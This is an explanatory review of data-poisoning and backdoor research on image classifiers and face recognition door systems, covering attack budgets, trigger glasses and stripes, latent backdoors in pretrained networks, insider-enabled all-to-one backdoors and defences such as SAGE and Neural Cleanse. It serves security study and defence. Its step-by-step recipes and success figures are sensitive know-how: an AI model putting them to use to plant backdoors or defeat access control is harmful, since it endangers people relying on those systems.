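Geiping and colleagues ran a harder test on Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a network on uploaded pictures without revealing its design. They uploaded one poisoned version of ImageNet, with changes to pixel values limited to 32, and had the service train on it five times. The false label was the top guess in one run and among the top five guesses in all of them.

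The percentages understate the attacker's task. On ImageNet, 0.1% of the training images is almost as many as the largest category holds. Since all the altered pictures come from one category, the attacker had to control nearly every Labrador picture in the collection, or about half of them for the 0.05% version. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) examined how much an outsider might realistically control by searching Google Images for ten category names and counting the websites behind the first 100 results. The largest single source, for "dog", supplied 14 pictures, and for most of the other names the top source supplied between five and nine. An attacker who controlled a tenth of an ImageNet category would hold 0.01% of the dataset, a fifth of the 0.05% budget.

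### The same attacks under common conditions

Schwarzschild and colleagues objected that nobody could compare the published success rates, because each attack was tested with its own network, training recipe and limit on visible changes. They also objected that some "clean-label" poisons no longer looked like their labels. Without a strict limit on pixel changes, feature collision smeared one image of a cat beyond recognition.

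A reproduction of feature collision, roughly as published, succeeded 92% of the time on CIFAR-10. Further tests changed one condition at a time. The success rate was 4% with a ResNet-18 as the victim and 7% with a limit of 8 on the change to each pixel. The original test had also used the same pictures for the first training and the retraining. When the first training used a different collection, as it would in practice, the rate was 16%.

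Their benchmark then tested several attacks under the same conditions, with a pixel limit of 8 and randomly chosen targets. The table gives success rates in percent for three of them. Bullseye Polytope, a successor to feature collision, surrounds the target's features with several poisons. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 100,000 small training images in 200 categories. "Known" means the attacker had the exact frozen layers, and "unknown" means the victim used a different network.

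| Attack | CIFAR-10, last layer, known | CIFAR-10, last layer, unknown | CIFAR-10, full training | TinyImageNet, last layer, known | TinyImageNet, last layer, unknown | TinyImageNet, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26 | not tested | not tested | 32 |

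The poisons made up 1% of the training data in the CIFAR-10 tests, and each figure comes from 100 trials, or 25 for full training on TinyImageNet. Retraining the last layer is dangerous if the attacker knows the layers beneath it, and much less so otherwise. Full training is harder to poison, but a 26% success rate is still alarming for an attack that leaves overall accuracy intact.

Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the most informative test for a door camera, since an attacker never has the camera's exact picture in advance. They mirrored the target image without changing the poison, and feature collision's success rate dropped from 92% to 7%. Convex Polytope, another attack in the same family, dropped from 88% to 40%. The drop may be smaller in practice because the victim networks in this test had not trained on mirrored pictures, whereas most modern networks do. Witches' Brew was not included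 in the mirror test.

An attacker could aim at many photographs of the same face instead of one. Geiping and colleagues tried several targets at once on CIFAR-10, altering 1% of the training images. The success rate per target fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four. With 16 targets it was 18%, even with 4% of the training images altered. Photographs of one person have more in common than those unrelated targets, so a face might be easier, but they did not test this.

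### Easy targets and hard ones

An average success rate can also hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to try to make 100 aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10 be misread as each of the nine other categories. They poisoned 1% of the training data and ran eight trainings for each combination of picture and category. The attack succeeded 79% of the time on average. It worked every time for 59% of the combinations, but less than 40% of the time for 17% of them.

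They could predict which pictures would be hard to poison without running any attack. They trained 100 networks on clean data for 40 rounds each and counted how often the networks classified each picture correctly at the end of a round. Pictures that the networks got right almost from the start were hard to poison. Among aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time against the 50 most consistently recognised pictures and 94% of the time against the 50 least consistently recognised. A finished network's confidence did not help predict difficulty, since it was near 100% for easy and hard targets alike.

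Part of that gap may have little to do with poison. Across all ten categories, clean networks already gave the attacker's label in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations, about one in eight. Xu and colleagues removed these combinations from a later analysis because they would count as successes even without an attack.

The difference between hard and easy pictures grows when the attacker poisons less of the data. For dogs, poisoning 1% of the data almost always worked, whichever picture the attacker chose. Poisoning 0.1% worked 26% of the time on the hard pictures and 66% of the time on the easy ones.

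The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, where consistently recognised pictures were no safer than others. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of pictures per category, 500, which makes the count unreliable. In the same test, they poisoned only 0.05% of the data (50 pictures, or a tenth of a category), and gradient matching still succeeded between 25% and 94% of the time, depending on the group of targets. The test covered only two pairs of categories, but it suggests that an attacker may not need to poison half of the Labrador pictures.

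### Adding noise or throwing pictures away

Training with differential privacy limits how much any one example can influence the finished network. The program caps the length of each gradient and adds random noise to it, which should mask the faint signal from a few poisoned pictures. On CIFAR-10, however, Geiping and colleagues had to give up more than 20 percentage points of ordinary accuracy to push the attack's success rate below 15%. An attacker who knows how much noise the developer will add can restore some of that success by allowing for the noise when making the poison.

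The other approach is to find the poisoned pictures and discard them. Geiping and colleagues tried a filter that removes pictures with the most unusual features for their category. Of the 500 pictures it discarded, 248 were poisoned, compared with 200 for random choice. Gradient matching leaves the poisoned pictures scattered among the clean ones, whereas feature collision makes them conspicuous by giving them the features of another category.

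Newer filters do better, with some help. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, assume that an expert has already examined 22 pictures from the suspect collection and confirmed 20 as clean, two from each category, and two as poisoned. Their program compares every other picture with these 22 and discards those that resemble the poisoned ones more. They compared it with three filters that need no confirmed poison. Deep k-NN discards a picture if its label disagrees with those of its nearest neighbours in feature space, Meta-Sift discards the 1,000 pictures it ranks as most suspicious, and EPIC discards pictures whose gradients are isolated from the rest. These are the averages over 20 trials against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned pictures and a pixel limit of 16:

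| Defence | Pictures discarded, of 50,000 | Poisoned pictures found, of 500 | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

Deep k-NN missed more than 90% of the poison, yet the attack nearly stopped working, and accuracy fell by almost five points even though the filter discarded less than half a percent of the pictures. The retraining probably differed from the undefended runs in some other way, which may also account for part of the improvement in the other rows. SAGE's ability to find the poison does not depend on this difference, and it finds poison far better than the other defenses do.

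When the developer retrained only the last layer, SAGE cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 95–100% to zero and lowered accuracy by at most one point. On TinyImageNet, it found only half of the poisoned pictures, and the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%. SAGE's weakness is that it needs two confirmed poisons, which somebody must find first. Han and colleagues cite a test in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned pictures of this kind.

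*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) describes a statistical test that also detected Witches' Brew poisoning on CIFAR-10. In the experiment, the test compared predictions based on the clean training set with predictions based on its poisoned version. People who download a dataset seldom have a clean version to compare it with, and anyone who did could train on that instead.

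### From ImageNet to a door

A supplier might turn a network trained on a poisoned ImageNet into a face matcher. Suppose the poison made the network label one photograph of an otter "Labrador retriever". ImageNet's labels don't identify individual people, and the supplier discards the output layer, so at most a distortion in the features could remain. That distortion would help an intruder only if it placed their face close to an employee's after further training on faces. Geiping and colleagues did not fine-tune their poisoned networks for another task, so they did not test for this effect.

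The nearest test is of a different attack. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, studied what they call latent backdoors, which an attacker hides in a public network, the teacher, and which become active in a student network that somebody else fine-tunes from it. Their face experiment used VGG-Face, a 16-layer network trained on 2.6 million photographs of about 2,600 people, and went as follows:

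1. The attacker collects 45 photographs of a person whom the teacher does not know but a future student will, and retrains the teacher to recognise that person.
2. The attacker computes a trigger, a coloured square covering 4% of the image, which gives any face features at layer 14 that resemble this person's.
3. The attacker adjusts the weights until the match is close.
4. The attacker puts the original output layer back, so that the person's name no longer appears anywhere, and publishes the network with the advice to leave the first 14 layers frozen.

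A victim then fine-tuned the last two layers, as advised, to recognise 65 people from the PubFig face collection, including the attacker's choice. The resulting network identified every face with the square on it as the chosen person. With one photograph of that person instead of 45, the attack still worked 92% of the time on average. The victim's training data was clean, so inspecting it would not have helped. A careful victim might have noticed that accuracy on faces without the square was 91.8%, compared with 97.4% when using a clean teacher.

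The attack depended on the frozen layers, and its success rate fell to zero when the victim also fine-tuned any layer before the fourteenth. The other defences that Yao and colleagues tried were poor. Blurring the input images, for example, brought the attack's success rate below 20% only when it also pushed the model's accuracy below 65%. Retraining more layers has a drawback too, because a developer with few pictures loses accuracy with each additional layer. Their student model was trained on about 6,000 pictures. A supplier with millions of face photographs can retrain every layer.

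This is good evidence that a hidden association can survive fine-tuning, but it is little evidence about poisoned images in ImageNet. The attacker edited the network's weights directly, which takes far more control than altering some of its training pictures. The teacher was trained on faces, the student was a closed-set classifier, and the intruder needed a trigger. A later section covers whether a backdoor can work in an open-set matcher.

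A second experiment comes somewhat closer to the ImageNet case, because the student's task differed from the teacher's. Yao and colleagues hid a backdoor in the face network that took effect when the victim fine-tuned its last layer to recognise irises, and the backdoor worked every time. The attacker had first retrained the teacher on iris pictures of other people. An attacker could perhaps prepare an ImageNet network for faces in the same way and offer it for download. A clean copy of ImageNet would then be no protection, because the backdoor would be in the downloaded weights.

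Feature collision is a more direct way to get through the door if the door uses a closed-set classifier and the employer retrains only the classifier's last layer on staff photographs. The attacker would need to add to those photographs a picture that looks like Alice but has the features of the attacker's own face. Shafahi and colleagues had in mind a supervised entrance, where a guard would stop somebody in strange glasses but a targeted attack lets the intruder arrive with an ordinary face. The benchmark suggests that this could work well if the attacker knew the frozen layers and could predict almost exactly what the door camera would record. However, an outsider cannot add a picture to the employer's staff photographs through ImageNet.

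## Face classifiers trained to respond to a pair of glasses

Targeted poisoning makes a network misclassify one particular photograph, but an intruder can't know exactly what picture a door camera will take. A backdoor avoids this problem because the network learns to respond to an object, which the intruder can wear in any light. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tested whether shop-bought glasses could serve as that object. In their scenario, the attacker is an insider at a company that uses facial recognition to control its doors. The insider can add a few dozen pictures to the training set but doesn't know the network or the rest of the data. The insider wants the system to identify anyone wearing the right glasses as a colleague who has access to more rooms.

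### Glasses too faint to notice

Chen and colleagues attacked two networks, using a dataset of about 600,000 YouTube video frames showing 1,283 people. They trained DeepID, which has nine layers, on these frames alone. VGG-Face had already been trained on other photographs, so they retrained only its last layer. Both networks identify each face as one of the 1,283 people. The researchers counted an answer only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85, because a real door-access system would probably also require a minimum confidence.

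To make a poisoned picture, they took a photograph of somebody else, blended in an image of the glasses and labelled the result with the target's name. For a pixel that the glasses cover, the new value is

$$x'=\alpha k+(1-\alpha)x,$$

where *x* is the pixel in the photograph, *k* is the pixel in the image of the glasses and α is the opacity. All other pixels stay the same. Suppose a patch of skin has the red, green and blue values (200, 150, 120), and the purple lens over it has (90, 30, 140). With α = 0.2, the red value becomes 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 200 = 178, and the whole pixel becomes (178, 126, 124), which is still a skin colour. With α = 1 it would simply be (90, 30, 140).

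The attacker can blend the glasses into the training pictures at α = 0.2, which makes them hard to see, and then wear the real, fully opaque glasses at the door. This is not clean-label poisoning, because the false labels are still visible. Anyone who knew the target's face would see a stranger under the target's name.

### How many pictures it took

These are some of the results for glasses that the researchers added digitally, both in training and in the test:

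| Network | Glasses | Opacity in training | Poisoned pictures | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepID | Purple sunglasses, medium | 1 | 57 | about 90% |
| DeepID | Purple sunglasses, medium | 0.2 | 57 | over 90% |
| DeepID | Black frames, large | 0.2 | 57 | 7% |
| DeepID | Black frames, medium | 0.2 | 115 | 22% |
| VGG-Face | Purple sunglasses, medium | 1 | 115 | 86% |
| VGG-Face | Purple sunglasses, medium | 0.2 | 577 | 85% |

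With 577 poisoned training pictures in which the glasses were faint, the attack on DeepID succeeded more than 90% of the time for every pair tested. Thin black frames probably need more poisoned pictures because they change less of the face than coloured lenses do. DeepID's accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for a network trained without poisoned data.

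Fifty-seven pictures are only about 0.01% of the dataset, but the attack is harder than that share makes it look because all 57 carry one person's name. The average person in the collection has about 470 pictures, so the poison would make up roughly a tenth of the pictures under that name. Chen and colleagues argue that counting pictures per person would not reveal the attack because the counts already vary widely. Their argument holds for YouTube frames, but an employer with 20 photographs of each employee would presumably notice 57 extra ones under one name.

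Five poisoned pictures were enough for a narrower attack, in which the network had to recognise one particular photograph as the target. The researchers planted five copies of the photograph with slight random noise added, then tested the network on the original and 20 fresh noisy copies. In all ten trials, the network recognised every test image as the target. A new photograph of the same intruder would differ from the planted one by much more than slight noise, so these results are little evidence that the attack would work on a door camera.

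### Real glasses in front of a camera

Chen and colleagues then photographed five friends from five angles, once in red-framed reading glasses and once in black sunglasses. They added the photographs of four friends to the training data, along with up to 180 digitally edited pictures, and tested the network on the fifth friend, whose face it had never seen. With the sunglasses and 40 poisoned pictures, two of the five friends passed for the target in every photograph. The other three never passed in all five, even with 200 poisoned pictures. With the reading glasses and 80 poisoned pictures, every friend succeeded from at least one angle. Each friend's success rate is based on only five photographs, so 20% means one photograph worked. One working angle could still be enough for an intruder at a door, who can turn their head and try again.

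In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test, with 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers wearing seven objects. They fine-tuned the last two layers of three face networks to tell the volunteers apart, on a training set in which a quarter of the pictures were poisoned. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over ten choices of target.

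| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Bandana | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| Coloured dot stickers | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| White tape | 98 | 81 | 95 |
| Clip-on earrings | 69 | 85 | 58 |

The earrings failed because of their position. When the researchers digitally moved them to the middle of the face and retrained VGG16, the success rate rose from 69% to 99%. Moving the sunglasses down to the neck cut their success rate from 99% to 81%. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the networks' decisions also showed that those regions were on the face itself.

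DenseNet seems to be an exception, since triggers off the face worked 86% to 100% of the time in the same test. But its accuracy on ordinary faces had fallen to between 63% and 82%. The backdoored networks could not rely on the earrings, so they had apparently learned to associate some facial features with the target. They therefore misidentified people who wore no trigger as the target, an error an owner would notice long before an attack.

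A poison rate of 25% is far beyond what most attackers could manage, so Wenger and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker. They added 65 celebrities from PubFig to their ten volunteers and chose a celebrity as the target. The attacker poisoned only a quarter of the volunteers' pictures and supplied no genuine pictures of the celebrity. Sunglasses still worked every time and the bandana 98% of the time, but the success rate for white tape fell to 68%.

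In another test, the researchers digitally pasted sunglasses into the training pictures, and real sunglasses then set off the backdoor about as well as pasted ones. Chen and colleagues had found that they also needed some real photographs. The later study's much higher poison rates, up to 40%, may explain the difference.

### Shifted triggers and other people's sunglasses

A wearer never places a trigger exactly as it appeared in training. Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, measured how much this matters, using a small patterned square instead of glasses. They took a published network with a backdoor that could identify 2,622 people, and altered the square before adding it to test pictures. The unaltered square worked 89% of the time on those people and almost always on 1,000 others. Moving, rotating, shrinking or partly covering the square reduced its success most, while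 sharpening it made almost no difference. They found no imperceptible change that brought the success rate below half.

Eight volunteers then held a printed copy of the square beside their faces in front of a webcam. The printed square fooled the network about as often as the digital version, but usually with lower confidence. A door set to open only at high confidence would therefore keep out some of these intruders.

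Their square worked better when it did not touch the face, the opposite of what happened with the earrings. One likely reason is that the square's pattern had been computed for this particular network, whereas nobody had optimised the earrings. Pasquini and Böhme also point out that many of the pictures in which the square did not touch the face contained small faces, which even a clean version of the network often got wrong. The backdoored network gave the target's name to many of the faces that the clean version got wrong.

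The attacker also has to keep innocent people from setting off the backdoor by wearing something similar. Chen and colleagues tried other glasses on their poisoned networks, and none set off the backdoor. In Wenger and colleagues' networks with the bandana backdoor, more than half of 26 common accessories, including hats and headbands, set it off over 50% of the time. Their sunglasses backdoor was more selective, and only one of 15 other pairs ever set it off. This was because three volunteers wore eyeglasses in their ordinary pictures, which taught the network not to identify people as the target just because they wore glasses. After the researchers removed those three people and retrained, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time. The attacker can reduce the problem by also planting correctly labelled pictures of people wearing similar objects.

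### Looking for poison in the pictures

Chen and colleagues tried discarding the 5% of training pictures farthest from the average picture, but this removed none of the poisoned ones. Starting from a clean pretrained network helped a little, since VGG-Face usually needed more poisoned pictures than DeepID, but it gave no extra protection against real glasses.

Wenger and colleagues tested two filters that examine activity inside the network. Both assume that poisoned pictures produce unusual activity, which is often true of pictures with an artificial block of pixels but less often true of faces with sunglasses. Spectral Signatures found 41% of the pictures with sunglasses, and Activation Clustering found 47% but also flagged most of the clean pictures. Removing the pictures that Spectral Signatures flagged and retraining the network lowered the attack's success rate by less than two percentage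 points. A third defence, STRIP, blends each picture arriving at the camera with other faces and flags it if the network's classification stays the same. Sunglasses fade when blended, and STRIP caught them 41% of the time.

A newer proposal is to show the pictures to general-purpose AI models that can describe images. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) asked five such models to look for suspicious stickers, makeup or accessories, and took a majority vote. In 200 face pictures, the vote caught all 27 poisoned ones and wrongly flagged six clean ones. The evidence is encouraging but thin, because the triggers were makeup and added patches, both of which the models had been instructed to look for, and nobody tested glasses at 20% opacity. Such a model would also have nothing odd to detect in a picture of someone wearing real glasses at a door.

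Wahida and colleagues also report that they repaired every poisoned picture, but their method adjusts the picture until a clean classifier gives the person's true name, so it needs that name as an input. The name would not be available with a door camera, which is used to identify the person.

### Reconstructing the trigger from the network

A buyer who receives a finished network may have no training pictures to inspect. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues applied trigger reconstruction to this problem. The method needs only the network and some clean pictures. For each name on the network's list, a program searches for a small change that makes the network give that name to any face. If one name needs a much smaller change than the others, the network probably has a backdoor. When Wenger and colleagues ran this test on their networks, it flagged 60% of those trained to respond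 to the dot stickers, 10% of those trained to respond to sunglasses and none of those trained to respond to the bandana or tattoos.

Raj, Pal and Arora (2021), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, adapted the method to objects that people can wear. Their program first looks for a change *v* that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[L\big(t,f(x+v)\big)+\lambda_1\,TV(v)+\lambda_2\|v\|_1\right],$$

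an average over clean pictures *x*. The first term is small when the network *f* gives the suspected name *t* to the altered face. *TV* adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours a solid patch over scattered speckles. The last term adds up the size of all the changes and keeps the patch small. The two λs set how much these preferences count.

The result is usually a coloured smear that nobody could wear. The program therefore compares it with a catalogue of 50 hats, masks, bow ties, false moustaches and sunglasses, and finds the position and size at which each object best matches the smear. It then pastes each object onto clean faces in that position and ranks the objects by how often the network classifies the resulting images as *t*.

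Raj and colleagues tested this on 50 DeepID networks, each with a different accessory as its trigger. For 74% of the networks, the program ranked an object of the right type and colour in its top five, compared with 56% when they tried every object in many positions. After they added 101 irrelevant objects to the catalogue, the figures were 68% and 38%. The catalogue held the same types of accessory as the attacker's collection, but a real defender could not be sure of such a match. Backdoors that needed two objects at once were much harder to identify, with a top-five rate of 20% on ten networks.

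The program is less useful for deciding whether a network has a backdoor at all. In tests on ten clean and ten poisoned networks, it flagged 94% of the poisoned ones and half of the clean ones. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, about 98% of the alarms would be false. Raj and colleagues suggest that the program had found accidental weaknesses in the clean networks, objects that happen to make a network mistake a face for somebody on the list. A buyer might want to know about these weaknesses too, but they are not evidence of an attack.

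Asking people to remove hats and glasses would defeat most of these triggers, but not all. In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) trained networks to respond to a smile or raised eyebrows, partly because border checks already forbid accessories. An expression changes much of the face and differs from person to person, so a program that searches for one small, fixed patch is poorly suited to finding this kind of trigger.

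### A door that enrols new people

All the successful attacks above were on closed-set classifiers. The intruder could be someone absent from the training data, like the fifth friend in the reading glasses, but the target had to be one of the people the classifier could name. A small office could use such a classifier to control its door if it retrained it after every new hire, but each retraining would give an insider another chance to add pictures. Most doors with facial recognition use open-set matchers instead.

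The VGG-Face results would not carry over to a door that compares embeddings. Chen and colleagues retrained only the last layer and left the embedding unchanged, so a supplier who discarded that layer would also discard the backdoor. DeepID is harder to judge because the poisoned pictures influenced every layer, and the glasses may have moved their wearers' embeddings towards the target's. The researchers recorded only which name the model output, and did not measure whether a wearer's embedding would be close enough to that of a new photograph of the target to pass a matcher's threshold.

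For an attacker to impersonate an employee who enrols after training, the glasses would need a more general effect, such as making the network match all their wearers to one another. The attacker would then get in only if somebody had enrolled while wearing them.

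## One poisoned component in a complete face recognition system

Le Roux and colleagues tested whether a backdoor in only one of a face recognition system's three networks (the face detector, the liveness check or the embedding network) can let an intruder through a door that uses an open-set matcher. They combined two detectors, two liveness checks and five embedding networks into 20 complete systems, and ran 15 attack scenarios that differed in target component and trigger.

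### A trigger that works as a shared key

The attack relies on an accomplice, an insider who is entitled to enrol. The insider wears the trigger during enrolment, and the system stores the resulting embedding as their template. Anyone who later wears the same trigger matches that template and gets in under the insider's name. Researchers call this an all-to-one backdoor because all the wearers match one enrolled person.

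To plant a backdoor in the embedding network, the attacker adds the trigger to training pictures of many different people and relabels them all as one person in the collection, say Bob. During training, the network learns to map any face with the trigger towards Bob's direction in the embedding space, and it still does so after the developer discards the naming layer. Bob doesn't have to be at the door, because the attack only requires the embeddings of faces with the trigger to be close to one another.

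In an invented example with three-number embeddings, Bob's direction is (0, 0, 1). Without the trigger, the insider's face has the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the intruder's has (0.8, −0.6, 0). The squared distance between them is 0.04 + 1.96 = 2, well above the threshold of 1.1 from the earlier example. With the trigger, the insider's embedding is about (0.1, 0.1, 0.99) and the intruder's is about (0, 0.14, 0.99). The squared distance is now about 0.01, which is below the threshold, so the door opens.

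An insider can already open the door, so the backdoor is useful mainly for letting other people in without the insider present, perhaps many times. Poisoning isn't the only way to do this. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes how a specially computed mask worn at enrolment can have the same effect on a network that hasn't been poisoned.

### Matching everyone without an accomplice

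A master-face backdoor would be far more dangerous because the intruder would match people who had enrolled normally, so nobody inside would have to help. Le Roux and colleagues recount that in 2021 Guo and colleagues built such a backdoor into a Siamese network, which compares two pictures to determine whether they show the same person. Guo's team interfered with the training so that the network output a match whenever one of the pictures showed the attacker's face. The attacker did not need to know the victims in advance, and the victims could enrol after the attack.

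The same idea worked poorly on modern embedding networks. Le Roux and colleagues tried two recipes. In one, they added the trigger to random training pictures and shuffled the names on them. In the other, they left the names alone and changed the training objective to pull the embeddings of faces with the trigger towards those of many ordinary faces, which an attacker can do only by controlling the training. Neither recipe made more than 15.2% of pairs match when only one person wore the trigger. That figure overstates how well the attack generally worked, because it comes from one network on a test collection that compares frontal pictures with profiles. The same network had a rate of only 0.9% on an easier collection, and the other four designs never exceeded 6.3%.

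The likely reason is that in a space of 512 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to a right angle, which is a squared distance of about 2. A point near one person's template is therefore far from nearly everybody else's. A Siamese network that learns the yes-or-no answer directly doesn't have this problem. Master faces have also done badly against unpoisoned matchers. According to *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026), which proposes a new master-face attack, earlier ones did no better than an impostor who made no effort when the attacker had between 5 and 30 attempts.

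### Whether altered pictures are enough

Researchers disagree about what an attacker must control to plant an all-to-one backdoor. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, found that the usual closed-set attacks performed poorly on open-set matchers, so they changed the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Dane's undergraduate thesis, *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2023), introduced the method and describes a loss with two parts. One part keeps the network behaving normally when there is no trigger, and the other produces the false matches when there is one. An attacker who can only add pictures to a public collection cannot change the loss.

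Le Roux and colleagues fine-tuned clean embedding networks on a collection in which one in 20 pictures carried the trigger and the false name. All five network designs learned the backdoor. They matched almost every pair of different people who both wore the trigger, while their accuracy on ordinary faces stayed about the same.

The number of people in the training data may explain much of the apparent contradiction between the two results. In the closed-set attacks that Voth and colleagues found inadequate, the network learned to distinguish between 5 and 100 people, and it matched faces poorly even when there was no trigger. With a hat as the trigger and ArcFace, a common design, the network trained on five people failed to match 98% of genuine pairs at a false acceptance rate of one in 1,000. With 100 people, it failed on 41%. Both error rates are too high for practical use, but the improvement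 suggests that having too few people caused much of the poor matching. The later experiments used a training set with thousands of people. Altering the loss may help an attacker, but it does not seem to be necessary when the training set is that large.

The false names seem to be necessary, at least for small triggers. Le Roux and colleagues also tried a clean-label version, in which they added the trigger only to genuine pictures of Bob. With a small random patch in the corner of the face, this attack never made more than 14% of pairs match. So a supplier would eliminate most of the danger from such a patch by comparing the pictures under each name and removing the strangers. With true names, stripes across the whole face worked better than the patch, but their success varied widely between networks.

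### Five hundred pictures in a million

One picture in 20 is far more than an outsider is likely to control, so the team lowered the poison rate step by step for one embedding network, MobileFaceNet, using the corner patch and false names. At a rate of 0.0005, the backdoor still worked on at least 99.5% of pairs in each of seven test collections. At 0.0001, it worked on at most 4.2%. These rates correspond to 500 and 100 poisoned pictures in a collection of a million, or 1,300 and 260 in a collection the size of VGG Face, which has 2.6 million.

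Le Roux and colleagues attribute the attack's sudden failure to forgetting. The network trains on batches of 1,024 pictures, so a poisoning rate of 0.0005 puts an average of 0.51 poisoned pictures in each batch, and a rate of 0.0001 puts 0.10. At the lower rate, about nine batches in ten contain no poison, and the network apparently forgets what it learned from one poisoned picture before the next arrives. The attack still worked at the higher rate, where about 60% of batches contain none, assuming a random order, so the network doesn't need a poisoned picture in every batch. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the team tried no rate between the two and did not vary the batch size. If it is right, training with larger batches makes a developer easier to attack.

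Buying expired domains wouldn't give an attacker enough pictures of any one person in VGG Face for this attack. A thousand dollars bought at least 0.17% of the dataset, more than three times the poisoning rate that worked here, but the attack needs all the poisoned pictures under one name, and the buyer can't move pictures between names. VGG Face has about 1,000 pictures per person, and only some of those are on domains for sale, so no single name could hold 1,300 poisoned pictures.

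The buyer could more easily spread the trigger across many names, which resembles the master-face recipe with the shuffled names. In the networks trained with that recipe, between 95.5% and 100% of pairs matched when both people wore the trigger, presumably because training tied such faces to no single name and the network gave them all much the same embedding. This is of limited use for getting around the naming problem, because the poison rate was 0.05, about 30 times what the thousand dollars buys, and the effect of the patch largely disappeared in complete systems. With MobileFaceNet it fell from 100% to 2.4%, and the team does not explain why.

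### Following a face from the camera to the lock

A backdoor that works on neatly cropped faces may fail once the picture has to pass through the other components. To measure this, Le Roux and colleagues define a survival rate:

$$\text{survival rate}=AP_{\text{detector}}\times FAR_{\text{liveness}}\times FAR_{\text{matcher}}$$

*AP* is average precision, which measures how reliably the detector finds the faces that carry the trigger. The liveness term is the share of those faces that the liveness check passes as live. The matcher term is the share of pairs of different people, both with the trigger, that the system accepts as the same person. The test used 4,096 pictures of 256 people. Half the pictures showed live faces and half showed fakes such as printed photographs. The live pictures alone give 2,088,960 pairs of different people.

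One of the triggers is a pattern of soft stripes, made from a sine wave and blended over the whole face at 30% opacity. In a system with a backdoor in MobileFaceNet, the detector scored 94.2% on striped faces, the liveness check passed 79.4% of them, and 95.3% of the remaining pairs matched:

$$0.942\times0.794\times0.953=0.713$$

The formula counts the detector and the liveness check once, but two faces have to pass them, the insider's at enrolment and the intruder's at the door. If the outcomes are independent, the result is 0.942² × 0.794² × 0.953 = 0.53. If the insider can retake the enrolment picture until it passes, the result is 0.71 again, so the survival rate is best read as the intruder's chance once the insider has enrolled.

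The other scenarios leave the embedding network clean and poison an earlier component. The team attacked the detector in two ways. In a face generation attack, the detector learns to report a face wherever it sees a certain pattern, even on a blank wall. The insider enrols the pattern, the intruder presents the same pattern, and the matcher correctly pairs the two. In a landmark shift attack, the detector finds the real face but reports the eyes and mouth as rotated by 30 degrees. The alignment step then rotates the face to correct a tilt that isn't there. The embedding network receives a crooked face unlike anything in its training data, and it gives many such faces similar embeddings.

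A poisoned liveness check learns to accept fake faces that carry the trigger. The team poisoned the training data by adding the trigger to fakes and changing their labels to "live". *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes a clean-label method that hides features of a fake face in images of live faces while changing their appearance as little as possible.

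These are some of the results, in percent, for systems built from the detector MobileNetV1, the liveness check AENet and the embedding network MobileFaceNet. Poison rates were between 0.05 and 0.1, and the team tried no lower rates for the detector or the liveness check.

| Poisoned component | Trigger | Detector score | Passed as live | Pairs matched | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, shifted landmarks | Stripes | 97.4 | 97.6 | 98.3 | 93.4 |
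| Detector, false face | Striped square | 99.9 | 72.7 | 98.8 | 71.8 |
| Liveness check | Stripes | 94.2 | 97.7 | 89.6 | 82.5 |
| Liveness check | Glasses | 97.0 | 86.6 | 62.5 | 52.5 |
| Liveness check | Patch | 99.3 | 43.3 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Embedding network | Stripes | 94.2 | 79.4 | 95.3 | 71.3 |
| Embedding network | Patch | 99.0 | 20.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 |

The glasses are a reshaped version of those Chen and colleagues used. On isolated faces, the poisoned liveness checks had passed at least 99.9% of fakes, whichever trigger was used. The patch was much less effective in the complete system, and a fourth trigger, a small pattern computed for the particular network, got only 7% of fakes through. Le Roux and colleagues suspect that the alignment step damaged this pattern.

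The 1.2% survival rate for a patch on a poisoned liveness check understates what that backdoor could do, because it counts only pairs of different people. An intruder could more simply hold up a photograph of an enrolled employee with the patch stuck to it, which needs no accomplice at enrolment. The photograph shows the employee, so the matcher should accept it unless the patch interferes. The share of fakes that passed the liveness check, 43% with the patch and 87% with the glasses, is probably a better measure of the risk.

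### Stripes that work without poison

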